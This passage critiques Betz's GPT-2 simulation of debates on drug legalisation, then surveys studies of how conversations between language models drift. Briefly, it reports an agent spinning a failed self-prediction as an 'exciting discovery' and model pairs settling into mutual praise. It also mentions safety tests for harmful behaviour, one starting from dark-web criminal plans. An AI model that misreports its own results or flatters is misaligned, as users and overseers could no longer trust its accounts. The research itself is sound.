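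Perplexities of 100 and 150 would also give an opinion of 0.6, but GPT-2 would then rate both sides' sentences as very unlikely, probably because the posts were about something else. Betz therefore also records the average of the two perplexities, which he calls pertinence. Somewhat confusingly, a lower pertinence means that the posts are more relevant. It is 12.5 in the earlier example and 125 in this one, and Betz takes a value above 20 as a sign that the debate has gone off topic.

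An agent with an opinion of 0.5 may not be neutral, because GPT-2 may assign some of the prepared sentences a higher probability than others even before it processes any posts. This difference affects every measurement. Betz notes that agents run by different language models would start from different positions even with empty lists. Changes in an agent's opinion are therefore more informative than the opinion's value at any one time.

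### Other ways to measure a model's opinion

Later researchers usually ask the model for its opinion. In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (2025), an agent reads an opponent's argument and says whether it accepts, rejects or ignores it. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) combines a choice between two opposing statements, a rating of agreement from 0 to 100, and the model's behaviour afterwards. These methods need a model that reliably answers in the required format, which GPT-2 was not trained to do. Betz's measure also involves no random draw, so it always gives the same result for the same list.

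Asking agents how probable they think a claim is has problems too, because their answers can be inconsistent. In *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, Imel and Qi (2026) took 2,304 situations from a running simulation and presented each one a second time in reverse, replacing the claim with its opposite and each probability *p* with 1 − *p*. An agent's two answers should add up to 1, but those of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, added up to 1.18 on average. When the researchers again showed the agents an official source that the agents had read earlier in the simulation, the average sum fell to about 0.89.

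The opinions Betz calculates always pass this test because his formula guarantees it, so passing is not evidence that GPT-2 is consistent. If the pro and con sentences swap places, the formula gives PPL(pro) / (PPL(pro) + PPL(con)). This and the original opinion add up to exactly 1, whatever the perplexities are.

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested whether the probabilities models assign to sentences behave like degrees of belief at all. They used models that, like GPT-2, had only been pretrained. According to Bayes' theorem, evidence that is twice as probable under one hypothesis as under another should double the odds in favour of the first. The researchers calculated from each model's own probabilities how far its odds should move, and compared this with how far they moved when the evidence was in the prompt.

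In the largest GPT-2, with 1.6 billion parameters, the odds moved in the right direction in 67.9% of 6,460 cases, where chance would give 50%. They typically moved only about a third as far as they should have. The best figure for any of the newer models listed was 75.8%. This partly supports treating probabilities as a rough measure of opinion. But the test only checks whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another, which they could be even if the model misjudged the evidence. Imran and colleagues also leave open whether such probabilities reflect the beliefs a model would act on.

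Their result probably applies to the version of GPT-2 that Betz used. His paper doesn't name the version, but his published code, *ada simulation*, includes a script for running many debates on a computing cluster, and the script specifies "gpt2-xl", the largest version.

### Where the debate starts

Betz took the first posts from Kialo, a website where people arrange arguments for and against a claim in a branching structure. Each contribution there supports or attacks the one above it, so a program can work out which side each one ultimately favours. Betz collected 660 posts on the legalisation of drugs, 442 of them for legalisation.

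Betz added an explicit conclusion to half of the posts he had retrieved. For example, his program added "So, legalization of drugs is a pretty good idea." to a post with the argument that prohibition doesn't prevent addiction, since otherwise there would be no addicts. He left the other half unchanged to keep the posts varied.

In the published script, each agent starts with five posts, so twenty agents start with at most 100 different posts. Agents that write add about 600 more over a debate, so GPT-2 generates most of the posts in those debates. In debates between listening agents, every post comes from Kialo.

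### What happened to the opinions

Betz combined the four rules with the three types of agent and ran 150 debates about drugs for each of the twelve combinations, 1,800 in total. He compared the opinions at step 150, using a clustering program to find groups of at least three agents whose opinions had been close together over the last three steps. He used three steps rather than one because opinions fluctuated so much that agents could briefly end up close together by chance.

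Betz counted a debate as a full consensus if more than 90% of the agents (at least 19 of the 20) belonged to a single group, and as bipolarised if more than 90% belonged to two groups.

| Agents and rule | Agents in a group | Groups per debate | Debates ending in full consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening, random | 6% | about 0.3 | none |
| Listening, homophily | over 70% | 1.65 | a substantial share |
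| Creative, any rule | 30–60% | 1.5–2 | under 2% |
| Narrow, any rule | over 90% | about 1 | over 70% |

Among listening agents, random copying produced hardly any groups, and individual opinions fluctuated more than in any other condition. With homophily, most agents ended up in groups, and a substantial share of debates ended in two camps or full consensus, much as in Mäs and Flache's model. Bounded confidence and confirmation bias also produced more grouping than random copying, but many agents stayed outside the groups, so very few debates ended in two camps or full consensus.

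Grouping and agreement did not always occur together. Confirmation bias brought the listening agents' opinions closer together overall than any other rule, although it rarely led to a full consensus. Betz suggests that agents who choose posts by content can come to agree without adopting each other's whole list. Opinions were furthest apart under bounded confidence.

Betz concluded that the numerical models' main findings about polarisation also hold for debates in English, at least when the agents only pass on existing posts. Opinions under homophily and confirmation bias were still changing when he stopped the debates at step 150, and he recommends much longer runs.

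When the agents wrote their own posts, the sampling settings mattered far more than the rule. Almost all narrow authors ended up in a group, whichever rule they followed, and more than 70% of their debates reached a full consensus. Betz also describes bipolarisation as frequent among them, though it could have occurred in fewer than 30% of their debates. Their opinions were the most stable of all and differed about a tenth as much as those of listening agents.

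Creative authors ended up somewhere in between. Compared with listening agents, they formed many more groups under the random rule and fewer under homophily.

Betz explains this with a feedback loop. An agent writes a post that fits the posts it already holds, other agents copy it, and their lists become more alike, so they go on to write similar posts. With the narrow setting, nothing interrupts this loop. With the creative setting, agents sometimes write something that goes against their group's view, and the group may break up. Betz says that a full explanation would need a closer analysis, and he did not measure how often posts spread in this way. His comparison of listening and writing agents also changes two things at once, because writing agents replace two posts per step and listening agents only one. Narrow and creative authors replace posts at the same rate, so the rate can't explain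 the difference between them.

The debates stayed on topic by Betz's measure of pertinence, on which lower scores are better. Scores were best among listening agents that copied at random and worse when agents wrote their own posts, but the averages stayed below 20. To Betz's surprise, the creative authors kept to the topic slightly better than the narrow ones.

When Betz added more listening agents under homophily or confirmation bias, full consensus became more common and bipolarisation rarer, perhaps because it was harder for a small group to cut itself off. Longer lists weakened the grouping, since an agent then needs more time to replace all of its posts. In debates between writing agents, neither change made much difference. Betz calls these checks preliminary and says that other topics and prompt wordings still need testing.

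### How agent 8 changed its opinion

These figures don't show whether a reader could make sense of an individual change of opinion. To illustrate such a change, Betz follows agent 8 through part of a debate between creative authors under bounded confidence. Opinions in this debate initially ranged from 0.4 to 0.8. They stayed far apart for about twenty steps, then moved closer together, and from step 65 onwards fluctuated around 0.55.

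Agent 8 started with a strong opinion in favour of legalisation, at 0.8. By step 17, its opinion had fallen to 0.64. At that point its list contained six posts for legalisation:

- Addiction treatment is expensive, and all drugs should be legal.
- Marijuana use in the Netherlands did not rise after decriminalisation.
- Legalising drugs related to date rape could draw attention to the issue and help to educate people about it.
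- The current system is not working, and it is absurd to lock people up for using drugs.
- People may pick up a few cakes at the supermarket if they want to, so why shouldn't they?
- People should be able to ingest anything they want.

The last of these had just arrived. The other two posts on the list were less clear-cut. One asked what "increase public health" means, and the other proposed limiting sales to adults.

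At step 18, two new posts replaced agent 8's posts about the cost of treatment and about limiting sales. The agent had written the first at the previous step, when it held no clear argument against legalisation. In it, the agent claimed that legalisation would leave many people with "personal vendettas against certain substances", which would probably lead to violent crime. The second was the claim that nearly 90% of inmates in federal prisons are there for drug crimes. Agent 8 had submitted this post earlier in the debate, then dropped it, and now copied it back from another agent. The agent's opinion fell to 0.54.

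Betz calls the reasoning about vendettas "somewhat awkward". He also points out that the prison figures could support either side, since someone could just as well cite them to argue that the state locks up too many people. But he thinks that, next to a post about violent crime, they mainly add to the gloomy picture, so the agent's shift in opinion towards the con side makes sense to him.

At step 19, the agent lost two more arguments for legalisation, about date rape drugs and people's freedom to ingest what they want. It copied two posts from its peers. One said that cocaine is highly addictive and that legalisation is "a really bad idea", and the other said that it is very easy to overdose on psychoactive substances. The agent's opinion fell to 0.49.

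The bounded confidence rule may have contributed to this second fall. If the program chose peers by their opinions at the previous step, as the rule states, agent 8 could copy only from agents with opinions between 0.60 and 0.68 at step 18, but from agents with opinions between 0.50 and 0.58 at step 19. The first fall would then have exposed it to agents less favourable to legalisation.

In two steps, the agent had gone from six posts for legalisation and none against to three for and four against. GPT-2's perplexity for the con sentences was about 1.8 times its perplexity for the pro sentences at step 17, and very slightly lower at step 19. Betz explains the change by the new balance of reasons and by their order. The four posts against legalisation came at the end of the list, where he says they in a sense "overwrite" the three before them. He chose the episode to show that the simulation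 does not just produce nonsense and that a reader can interpret the agent's change of opinion as reasonable, but he notes that it is not meant to be representative.

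## Does Betz's simulation show that the model responds to reasons?

Betz thinks that the success of the drug debates reveals something about GPT-2 itself. His argument, at the end of *Natural-Language Multi-Agent Simulations of Argumentative Opinion Dynamics*, has three steps:

1. The simulation succeeded: the debates kept going, and the agents adjusted their opinions rationally.
2. If GPT-2 could not process reasons at all, this success would be "quite miraculous and unexplainable".
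3. GPT-2 therefore has at least a minimal ability to process reasons and respond to them sensibly.

The word "rationally" in the first step comes close to assuming the conclusion, since agents that adjust their opinions rationally are already responding to reasons. The argument is more interesting if the first step is only that the posts stay on topic and the changes of opinion look sensible, both of which a reader of the debates can observe. The question is then whether GPT-2 could have produced such debates without responding to reasons.

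### An inference to the best explanation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) illustrates inference to the best explanation with two friends who have fallen out badly. Someone then sees them jogging together, and the best explanation seems to be that they have made up. But if they turn out to be former business partners with financial matters to discuss, that conclusion is much less secure, because those matters would also be a good explanation for why they were together.

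The inference also depends on which explanations people have thought of. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected that it may lead us to believe "the best of a bad lot". Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, replies that people should draw the inference only once they have justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations, which will usually be fairly late in an inquiry. By that standard, Betz drew the inference too early, because the only alternative he mentions is a miracle, and several others were easily available in 2021.

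His wording resembles an argument by Hilary Putnam, who held that the success of science would be a miracle if scientific theories were not at least roughly true. Dyck (2023), in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, restates it in terms of probabilities. Success is very likely if a theory is roughly true and very unlikely if it isn't, so a successful theory is probably roughly true. The philosopher Colin Howson objected that this ignores how probable the theory was to begin with. Suppose a medical test gives the right result 95% of the time, and one person in a thousand has the disease. Someone who tests positive has a less than 2% chance of being ill, because most positive results come from the many healthy people.

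The same calculation shows how much a rival explanation weakens Betz's argument. Suppose, for illustration, that a sensible-looking debate has a probability of 0.9 if GPT-2 responds to reasons, and 0.6 if it only reacts to words such as "legal" and "illegal". Someone who initially considers these two explanations equally likely, and ignores all others, starts with odds of 1 to 1. Seeing such a debate multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which raises the probability that GPT-2 responds to reasons from 50% to 60%.

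Now suppose that a controlled experiment produces a result that has a probability of 0.9 if GPT-2 responds to reasons and 0.1 if it reacts to words. This result multiplies the odds that GPT-2 responds to reasons by 9, which raises the probability from 50% to 90%. A sceptic who started at 10% would end up at about 14% after the sensible-looking debate, but at 50% after the experiment. The experiment's result is stronger evidence because it is unlikely if GPT-2 reacts to words, although both results are equally likely if GPT-2 responds to reasons.

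In *The No Miracles Argument without the Base Rate Fallacy*, Dawid and Hartmann (2017) try to do without the initial probability, defending a version of Putnam's argument that they think avoids Howson's objection. According to Dyck, they show that a successful theory is more likely than not to be roughly true if theories overall succeed more than twice as often as false theories do. To apply this rule to language models, researchers would have to test many models in the same way. If models that only react to words succeeded 60% of the time, the overall success rate would have to exceed 120%, which is impossible. With a control that such models pass only 10% of the time, an overall rate above 20% would be enough.

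### Verdicts in the posts

A post that nearly repeats one of Betz's prepared claims, such as "All drugs should be legal", may raise that claim's probability whether or not the post gives a good reason. The agents' lists often contained such posts, because Betz had added explicit conclusions to half of the Kialo posts.

At step 17, for example, Agent 8's list included a post that ended with "I believe all drugs should be legal." The list lost this post at step 18 and gained one at step 19 that called legalisation "a really bad idea". No other post on the three lists takes such a clear position on legalisation.

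| Step | Plain verdicts for legalisation | Plain verdicts against | Opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 18 | 0 | 0 | 0.54 |
| 19 | 0 | 1 | 0.49 |

Someone who counted only these verdicts and ignored the arguments would have predicted that the opinion would fall at both steps. But the arguments changed at the same time and in the same direction, so we can't tell from this episode whether the verdicts or the arguments caused the falls. Benchmarks with statistical cues have the same problem.

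Betz had recently found that GPT-2 relied on a cue of this kind in another task. In *Thinking Aloud*, Betz, Richardson and Voigt (2021) tested the largest version of GPT-2 on puzzles made of simple rules. In one, Jill is green, anyone who is green is loud, anyone who is loud is guilty, and anyone who is empty is innocent. The possible answers were that Jill is guilty, that she is not guilty and that she is innocent. They treated the answer GPT-2 gave the highest probability as its choice, much as the simulation compares sentences for and against legalisation.

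GPT-2 seemed to choose mainly by how often the key word of an answer appeared in the "then" parts of the rules. It did well when the irrelevant rules happened to mention the right word, but worse than guessing when many of them mentioned a wrong one. Its performance did not change when the researchers replaced all the "if" parts with unrelated or nonsensical statements, so that the rules no longer supported any answer. They concluded that GPT-2 does not, by itself, reason deductively on these puzzles.

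GPT-2 may do better with ordinary prose about drugs than with rules about green and loud people. Still, the puzzles and the simulation get answers from the model in much the same way, so the finding makes it more plausible that verdicts influenced the agents' opinions.

The nonsense rules also suggest two controls for the simulation. Betz could have replaced the reasons with nonsense while keeping the verdicts, or removed the verdicts while keeping the reasons. If GPT-2 responds to reasons, replacing them should eliminate many of the changes of opinion, and removing the verdicts should leave most of the changes intact.

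A stricter control would reverse the reasons, as Niven and Kao's mirrored items do. One of agent 8's posts states that marijuana use in the Netherlands has not increased since decriminalisation. Without the "not", the post becomes an argument against legalisation, although nearly all its words are the same. If the model responds to reasons, the agent's opinion should be lower with the altered post than with the original. GPT-2 might well have failed this test, since Betz and colleagues found that it handled the puzzles worse when they contained negations.

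### Agreement, order and familiar arguments

Betz's prompts include a sentence in which the speaker more or less agrees with its peers. The measurement therefore shows which conclusion GPT-2 predicts for a speaker who agrees with the posts, not whether GPT-2 rates the posts as good arguments. Even a perfect reader would predict a conclusion in favour of legalisation after eight terrible arguments for it, because the speaker has just agreed with them. An agent in the simulation can drop a bad argument by chance, but it cannot reject one that it has read.

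Researchers could test the effect of this sentence by replacing it with a neutral one, or with a statement that the speaker disagrees. If GPT-2 keeps track of what the speaker accepts, disagreement should push the measured opinion the other way. They could test whether GPT-2 also weighs arguments by comparing strong and weak arguments for the same side, keeping the verdicts the same and the prompt neutral.

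Betz also attributes agent 8's fall at step 19 partly to the order of the posts, since the arguments against legalisation came last. But an argument's position is not a reason to believe it, so the more of the fall that is due to position, the less evidence it provides that GPT-2 responds to reasons.

Researchers could control for order by shuffling the posts and measuring the opinion again. Eight posts have 40,320 possible orders, so they would have to test a sample. The measurement involves no random draw, so any difference in opinion between two orders of the same posts must come from the order. Agent 8's opinion fell by 0.05 between steps 18 and 19. If shuffling the posts at step 19 often changed the opinion by that much, the fall would be weak evidence that the arguments had an effect.

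GPT-2 may have written plausible posts because the arguments were familiar. It had almost certainly seen similar ones in training, and perhaps even some of the Kialo posts, which were on the web. A debate about an invented case, such as whether a fictional town should ban a fictional machine, could test this. The posts would describe how the machine works, and a sensible new argument would have to use that description.

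### One episode out of millions

The simulation produced about 5.4 million measured opinions (1,800 debates with twenty agents and 150 steps each). Betz's detailed case for reasonable changes of opinion rests on three consecutive measurements of one agent. This example can show that a sensible-looking change occurs, but not how often such changes occur or how often opinions move in a direction that makes no sense.

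When Betz interpreted the posts, he also knew which way the agent's opinion had moved. This matters most for the ambiguous post about federal prisons. If the opinion had risen, he could have read that post as an argument for legalisation.

Agent 8's post predicting violent crime is harder to explain. Betz explains why the agent's opinion fell once this post was on its list, but not why an agent with six arguments for legalisation and none against would write it. The creative setting may be the main cause. If so, the agent's change of opinion began partly by chance, with a post that didn't follow from its own reasons.

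A fairer test would show other readers the lists before and after each of a random sample of changes, without the measured opinions, and ask them to predict whether the opinion rose or fell. If their predictions matched GPT-2's measured opinions much more often than chance, the changes would be intelligible even to people who didn't already know the answer. The readers would also need versions of the lists without verdicts, since they too could use the verdicts.

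The results for whole debates can't replace such a test. The homophily rule makes the agents' lists more alike, so their opinions can converge or split into two camps even if the measurement depends only on verdicts. Mäs and Flache's agents, which just average numbers, also form camps. Betz could have tested whether GPT-2 adds anything by running the same debates with a simple count of verdicts in its place. If the count had produced the same groups, the groups would not be evidence that GPT-2 understands arguments.

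### What speaks for Betz

None of these rival explanations refutes Betz. They show that his results would be unsurprising even if he were wrong, but nobody has shown that any of them explains the 2021 debates. He also claims very little. In the preprint, he emphasises the word "might" when he suggests that the simulation might have repercussions for AI, and in both versions he attributes only "minimal" argumentative capabilities to GPT-2. A model can have such capabilities and still be swayed by verdicts and by the order of posts, as people sometimes are.

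The results do fit his claim. In the episode he describes, the opinion fell as arguments for legalisation gave way to arguments against it. The debates also stayed on topic, on average, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the prompt for a new post mentions the legalisation of drugs at the beginning and end. Measurements with no posts, or with posts about something else, would show how much of the agents' focus came from the prompt alone.

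Some of the rival explanations also imply that GPT-2 has a modest ability. Many posts have no explicit verdict, and if GPT-2 predicts the right conclusion from those posts, it must detect which side they support. That takes more than counting the words "legal" and "illegal", though it may only require learning which phrases are common in texts on each side. The largest GPT-2 also did better than chance in the Bayesian test by Imran and colleagues, which is some independent evidence of this ability.

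The answer depends on what responding to reasons requires. If GPT-2 only has to register which side a text supports and continue accordingly, it could probably do so to some extent, and the simulation is weak evidence that it did. If it also has to distinguish good arguments from bad ones, the simulation provides almost no evidence, because Betz never varied the quality of the arguments.

Betz pointed out that researchers could insert chosen posts into a running debate to study fallacies and the effects of wording. The same method would work for posts with reversed reasons or missing verdicts.

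### The debate as one model's talk with itself

Betz also argues that if the whole debate is one agent thinking a topic through, it suggests that language models are capable of sensible self-talk. He says this is consistent with two earlier studies in which models generated additional text before answering a question.

In *Unsupervised Commonsense Question Answering with Self-Talk* (Shwartz, West and colleagues, 2020), a model finished questions that began with phrases such as "What is the purpose of" and then generated answers to the completed questions. For a puzzle about which of two people found a job less quickly, one question might be about the purpose of an internship. The program added each answer, called a clarification, to the original puzzle and chose the solution to which a model then assigned the highest probability. This improved results substantially on four of six benchmarks.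 The score of the best set-up rose from 63.4% to 69.5% on a test of everyday physical knowledge, but fell from 34.0% to 26.9% on a test of general common sense.

Shwartz and colleagues then looked at clarifications that had turned a wrong answer into a right one. Human judges considered most of the understandable ones relevant and factually correct, but only about 40% helpful for solving the problem. The researchers suggest that some of the others helped by adding relevant words. Self-talk can therefore improve a model's answers even when a human reader can't see how.

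In the other study, *Thinking Aloud*, GPT-2 commented on the puzzles about people like Jill before answering. The comments raised accuracy by up to nine percentage points in the harder cases, and by as much as 24 points when they were especially faithful to the puzzle. But GPT-2 still seemed to choose its answer by how often the key words occurred. The comments helped because they contained the right word more often. When the researchers repeated the correct answer four times before GPT-2 chose, accuracy rose above 80%.

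Betz and colleagues summed this up by saying that the reasoning is in the generated text, while "the final prediction remains 'stupid'". This supports Betz's case to some extent, because a useful comment has to draw on the puzzle's rules, and some of GPT-2's comments did. But about half the comments from one method were a single sentence repeated four times.

The opinions in the drug debates come from the same kind of final prediction that relied on word counts in the puzzles, so if GPT-2 reasoned at all in the debates, it probably did so when writing the posts. The best evidence would be a new post that correctly develops or answers an earlier one, but Betz gives no figures on how often this happened. The drug debates also have no right answer to check whether the self-talk improved anything.

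### Models trained to hold consistent beliefs

Betz returned to the subject of belief in 2023 with much stricter tests. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson studied whether a language model can hold consistent degrees of belief and revise them when it learns something new. They trained 60 T5 models from scratch on an artificial language, rather than using GPT-2 or English. The language has 200 names and two relations, which work like "smaller than" and "greater than".

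The training texts came from simulated authors who each had consistent beliefs about the order of the names but disagreed with one another on some points. To measure a model's belief that *a* is smaller than *b*, the researchers hid the relation between the two names and took the probability the model gave to "smaller than". They could check these probabilities against exact rules. For example, a model that believes that *a* is smaller than *b* and *b* is smaller than *c* should also believe that *a* is smaller than *c*. Changing the order of two pieces of evidence should not change a belief, as in the control with shuffled posts.

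After this initial training, the models often broke the rules. Some violated more than 15% of the constraints of the *a*, *b*, *c* kind, and the order of the evidence affected their beliefs. The researchers then had each model write texts based on its strongest beliefs and trained it further on those texts, mixed with some of the original ones. Over 300 rounds of this self-training, the models became more consistent on most measures.

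Betz and Richardson then introduced a statement that contradicted something all the simulated authors had taken for granted. With continued self-training, the models came to accept the statement and adjusted related beliefs, roughly in the direction that Bayes' theorem requires. Betz and Richardson call them "at most, noisy Bayesian agents". When the models were trained on the new statement together with their old beliefs, but without self-training, their beliefs became inconsistent and almost uninformative. This comparison shows that self-training made the difference, and the drug debates lacked a control of this kind.

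The experiments do not confirm the earlier claim about GPT-2, because the T5 models revised their beliefs through further training, while only GPT-2's prompt changed during the debates. The artificial language also leaves out most of what makes arguments about drugs difficult, such as vague words and conflicting values. Betz and Richardson wanted to show that a suitably trained language model can be rational in some respects, and one good example is enough to show this. That example is evidence of what such models could become, which is closer to Betz's word "potential" than to "capacities".

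They were more sceptical about the pretrained models of the time, which they considered "not doxastic, let alone epistemic agents", meaning that the models had no beliefs, let alone knowledge. Such a model could still have a minimal ability to respond to reasons, since it may continue one text sensibly and contradict itself in the next. But their view is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the 2021 paper, in which agents run by such a model hold opinions and reasonably revise them.

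Betz and Richardson propose letting several self-training models read and grade one another's texts, write replies and learn from the exchange. A change of position in such a debate could last after the argument that caused it was no longer in the prompt.

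## What does it show if a conversation between models keeps going?

Betz describes the drug debates as a "self-sustaining, sensible conversation". That a conversation sustains itself is the easiest property to observe, since anyone can see that a debate is still running after 150 steps. But a conversation can keep producing text without staying coherent or on topic, and it can stay coherent and on topic without making progress. It makes progress if later turns contain something that earlier turns made possible, such as a corrected mistake, a solved problem or a better-supported view. Continuing, staying coherent and on topic, and making progress differ greatly in difficulty, and so in what they show about a model.

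### Two programs talking in 1972

A program needs very little cognitive capacity to keep producing text. On 18 September 1972, PARRY, a program running at Stanford, held a conversation with DOCTOR, a program running in Massachusetts. PARRY imitated a paranoid patient. DOCTOR, a version of Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, imitated a therapist. The computer scientist Vint Cerf published the full record as *PARRY Encounters the DOCTOR* (1973), which shows that DOCTOR mostly used stock phrases or turned the patient's words around by swapping the pronouns. For example, DOCTOR responded to PARRY's "I don't get you" with "Do you wish that you did get I?"

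Six of PARRY's 63 lines were "I went to the races." The conversation ended only because PARRY said "Goodbye", and DOCTOR replied with a bill for $399.29.

The exchange even has a topic, crooked gambling on horses, and some of its lines are apt. PARRY complains several times that DOCTOR keeps asking the same questions, which is true. But one passage suggests that the lines were only shallowly connected. PARRY says DOCTOR has a one-track mind, DOCTOR asks why, and PARRY answers that it used to go to the track every week. The word "track" probably triggered the answer. The two roles also hide much of this shallowness, because a reader expects abrupt changes of subject from a paranoid patient and empty questions from a therapist.

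Today's agents can run for much longer, but the scaffold is partly responsible for that. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents that ran for about twelve weeks with no assigned task. A timer woke each agent at regular intervals. Early on it did so every five minutes, and one agent spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. People also created accounts for the agents and repaired failures. Masumori and colleagues call the project a proof of concept. The twelve-week run is evidence about the timer, the budget and the repairs as well as about the models.

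### Where debates between models end up

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) followed what models wrote from turn to turn in 20-turn debates on 20 topics, including the death penalty, zoos and school uniforms. They were looking for attractors, a mathematical term for states that a system tends to settle into. Each debate opened with a neutral remark. One agent had instructions and reasons to support a statement about the topic, and the other to oppose it. In self-play, both agents used the same model, and in mixed play they used different ones.

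The paper's abstract mentions seven models, but its method section lists ten. The ten include two versions each of Google's Gemini Flash and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, but the main results have only one entry for each family, which leaves eight. One of the eight, Claude Opus 4.5, took part only in self-play, and only for ten turns because of its cost. The other seven were used in the mixed pairs. Most of them are small or cheap, and much stronger models have come out since.

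Ko and Geiping used a program that turns each reply into a vector of 384 numbers. Each reply is then a point in a space where replies with similar meanings are close together, and a debate is a path through that space. A reply's position depends heavily on its topic, so they subtracted the average vector of all replies on the same topic. The resulting vector represents how a reply about zoos, for example, differs from other replies about zoos.

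In self-play, different models' paths started close together and then separated. By the last turn, each model's replies tended to lie in a separate region. The plots show the same pattern when neither agent had a side to defend. Ko and Geiping repeated some of the debates with different random draws, and the repeats ended in regions similar to those of the original debates.

To measure how distinct the regions are, they calculated a separation score from the end points, meaning the vectors of the final replies. For a model A and its nearest rival B, the score is

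S(A) = D(A, B) / W(A)

W(A) measures the spread of A's end points as their average squared distance from their centre. D(A, B) is the average squared distance between an end point of A and an end point of B. The scores range from 1.50 for Nvidia's Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping interpret a score above 1 to mean that the nearest rival's end points are farther away than the model's own spread, and conclude that every model has a region separate from its rivals.

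But the score can never be below 1, because D(A, B) is the sum of both spreads and the squared distance between the two centres, and the score divides that sum by A's spread. Suppose, for simplicity, that A and B both have the numbers 0 and 2 as end points. Each set then has a centre of 1 and a spread of 1. The squared distances between the two sets are 0, 4, 4 and 0, with an average of 2, so the score is 2 even though both models end in exactly the same places.

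The distance between the centres is more informative, and one can calculate it from the published figures. The squared distance between Nemotron's centre and Gemini Flash's is about 0.12, while Nemotron's spread is about 0.37. Nemotron's final replies on different topics are therefore typically farther from their own centre than that centre is from Gemini Flash's.

Ko and Geiping also report a measure without this flaw, the silhouette, which compares an end point's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group. It ranges from −1 to 1, and values near 0 mean the groups overlap. On a two-dimensional summary of the data, the silhouette was 0.066 when they grouped the end points by model and −0.032 when they grouped them by topic. The grouping by model is weak, though a test with shuffled labels suggests it is not due to chance. The comparison also favors the grouping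 by model, because they had already removed much of the topics' influence by subtracting the topic averages.

For five of the eight models, the replies on different topics were farther apart at the end of the debates than at the beginning. So although the models have characteristic tendencies that appear across topics, they do not all converge on one fixed ending.

A separate language model scored the replies in the debates for agreement on a scale from −1 to 1, and the average rose from 0.28 in the first few turns to 0.69 in the last few. The share of rebuttals fell from 16% to 6%. In a debate about school uniforms, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite ended up repeatedly praising each other's commitment. When models debated copies of themselves, GPT-4.1 nano settled into near-identical paraphrases and Nemotron into repeated slogans, while Claude Haiku 4.5 increasingly commented on the conversation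 itself.

Many of these debates stopped making progress well before they ended. For the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models, the overlap in wording between consecutive turns rose to between 0.67 and 0.85, where 1 means identical. For Grok and Claude it rose only from about 0.13 to about 0.2, so conversations can have a characteristic ending even when consecutive turns share little wording. The conversations also moved steadily away from their opening topics.

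### The "spiritual bliss" pattern

Anthropic had already reported a more striking drift in May 2025, in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a document about the model's behaviour and risks. It connected two copies of the model and gave them minimal instructions, such as "You have complete freedom". In at least 90% of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations were about cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emojis or blank space to represent silence.

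The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 conversations of 30 turns each, about 96 times per conversation on average. One conversation contained 2,725 copies of a spiral emoji. Anthropic called this pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor and had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

Such open instructions left little to discuss, so a drift towards the model's usual themes is less surprising than it would be in a debate. But the pattern also appeared when the model had a task. In automated tests for harmful or uncontrollable behaviour, about 13% of interactions showed it within 50 turns. One began with plans for a criminal network on the dark web and ended with lines such as "The pathless path is walked."

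When Anthropic gave the copies the option to stop, they ended their conversations after about seven turns, usually after discussing philosophy and thanking each other but before exchanging emojis and falling silent. The longer conversations continued because the software kept requesting turns. A conversation that reaches turn 30 without the option to stop is therefore not evidence that the model had that much to say.

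Conversations between later Claude models drift towards other topics. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of similar tests by Anthropic, gives the most common topic for each model. For Haiku 4.5 it was the conversation itself, in about half of the cases, which fits what Ko and Geiping found in debates with assigned sides. For Opus 4.6 it was "performativity", in about 46%. For Opus 4 it was still consciousness, but in only about 35%. That figure is hard to compare with the one in the original system card, because the tests used different opening instructions and a conversation can mention consciousness without being mainly about it.

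### Agents without a task

A model can drift in this way without a partner. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) told single agents, "You have no external task and can do what you want". Each agent worked in ten cycles, and its final output in one cycle became its input in the next. It could store notes and send messages to a human operator, who only replied to them. Szeider ran six models three times each and sorted the 18 runs into three patterns.

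| Pattern | Runs | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a project | 7 | GPT-5 (3), o3 (3), Grok 4 (1) |
| Experimenting on itself | 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 (2), Gemini 2.5 Pro (1), Grok 4 (1) |
| Philosophising about its own nature | 7 | Claude Opus 4.1 (3), Gemini 2.5 Pro (2), Claude Sonnet 4 (1), Grok 4 (1) |

Three of the models followed the same pattern in every run, while Grok 4 followed a different one each time. Szeider suspects the patterns reflect the models' training data and design, and he does not treat them as signs of self-awareness. Some consistency was to be expected anyway, because each model had only three runs and all were sampled at temperatures between 0 and 0.2.

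Some of these runs look like progress. One agent based on o3 chose to study ant colonies, came up with an algorithm that uses "negative pheromones" to mark bad routes, and wrote a program to test it. In the last cycle, it went through the program step by step and listed four bugs. The work is coherent over many cycles, with later steps clearly building on earlier ones. But the agent could not execute the program, so the run does not show whether the algorithm works.

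In another run, an agent based on Gemini predicted that it would begin the next cycle by messaging the operator. It read its notes instead. It then called the failed prediction an "exciting discovery" and made a vaguer prediction about which type of action would come first. An agent that can present any result as a success can keep going indefinitely without learning much.

### How far the drift counts against the models

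If debates on zoos and on the death penalty both end in mutual praise, a habit of the model explains both endings better than the arguments do. So to the extent that conversations end the same way whatever their topic, they are evidence against the view that the agents were responding to content. The same worry applies to the consensus among Betz's narrow authors, which he attributed to a feedback loop.

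However, agents can drift and still respond to each other. Ko and Geiping mention the blogger Scott Alexander's explanation of the "spiritual bliss" pattern, in which each copy returns a slightly stronger version of its partner's tendencies until small biases become large ones. If this is right, each reply depends closely on the one before it, but more on its tone than its arguments. Similarly, two friends whose conversations always end with football may still have listened to each other.

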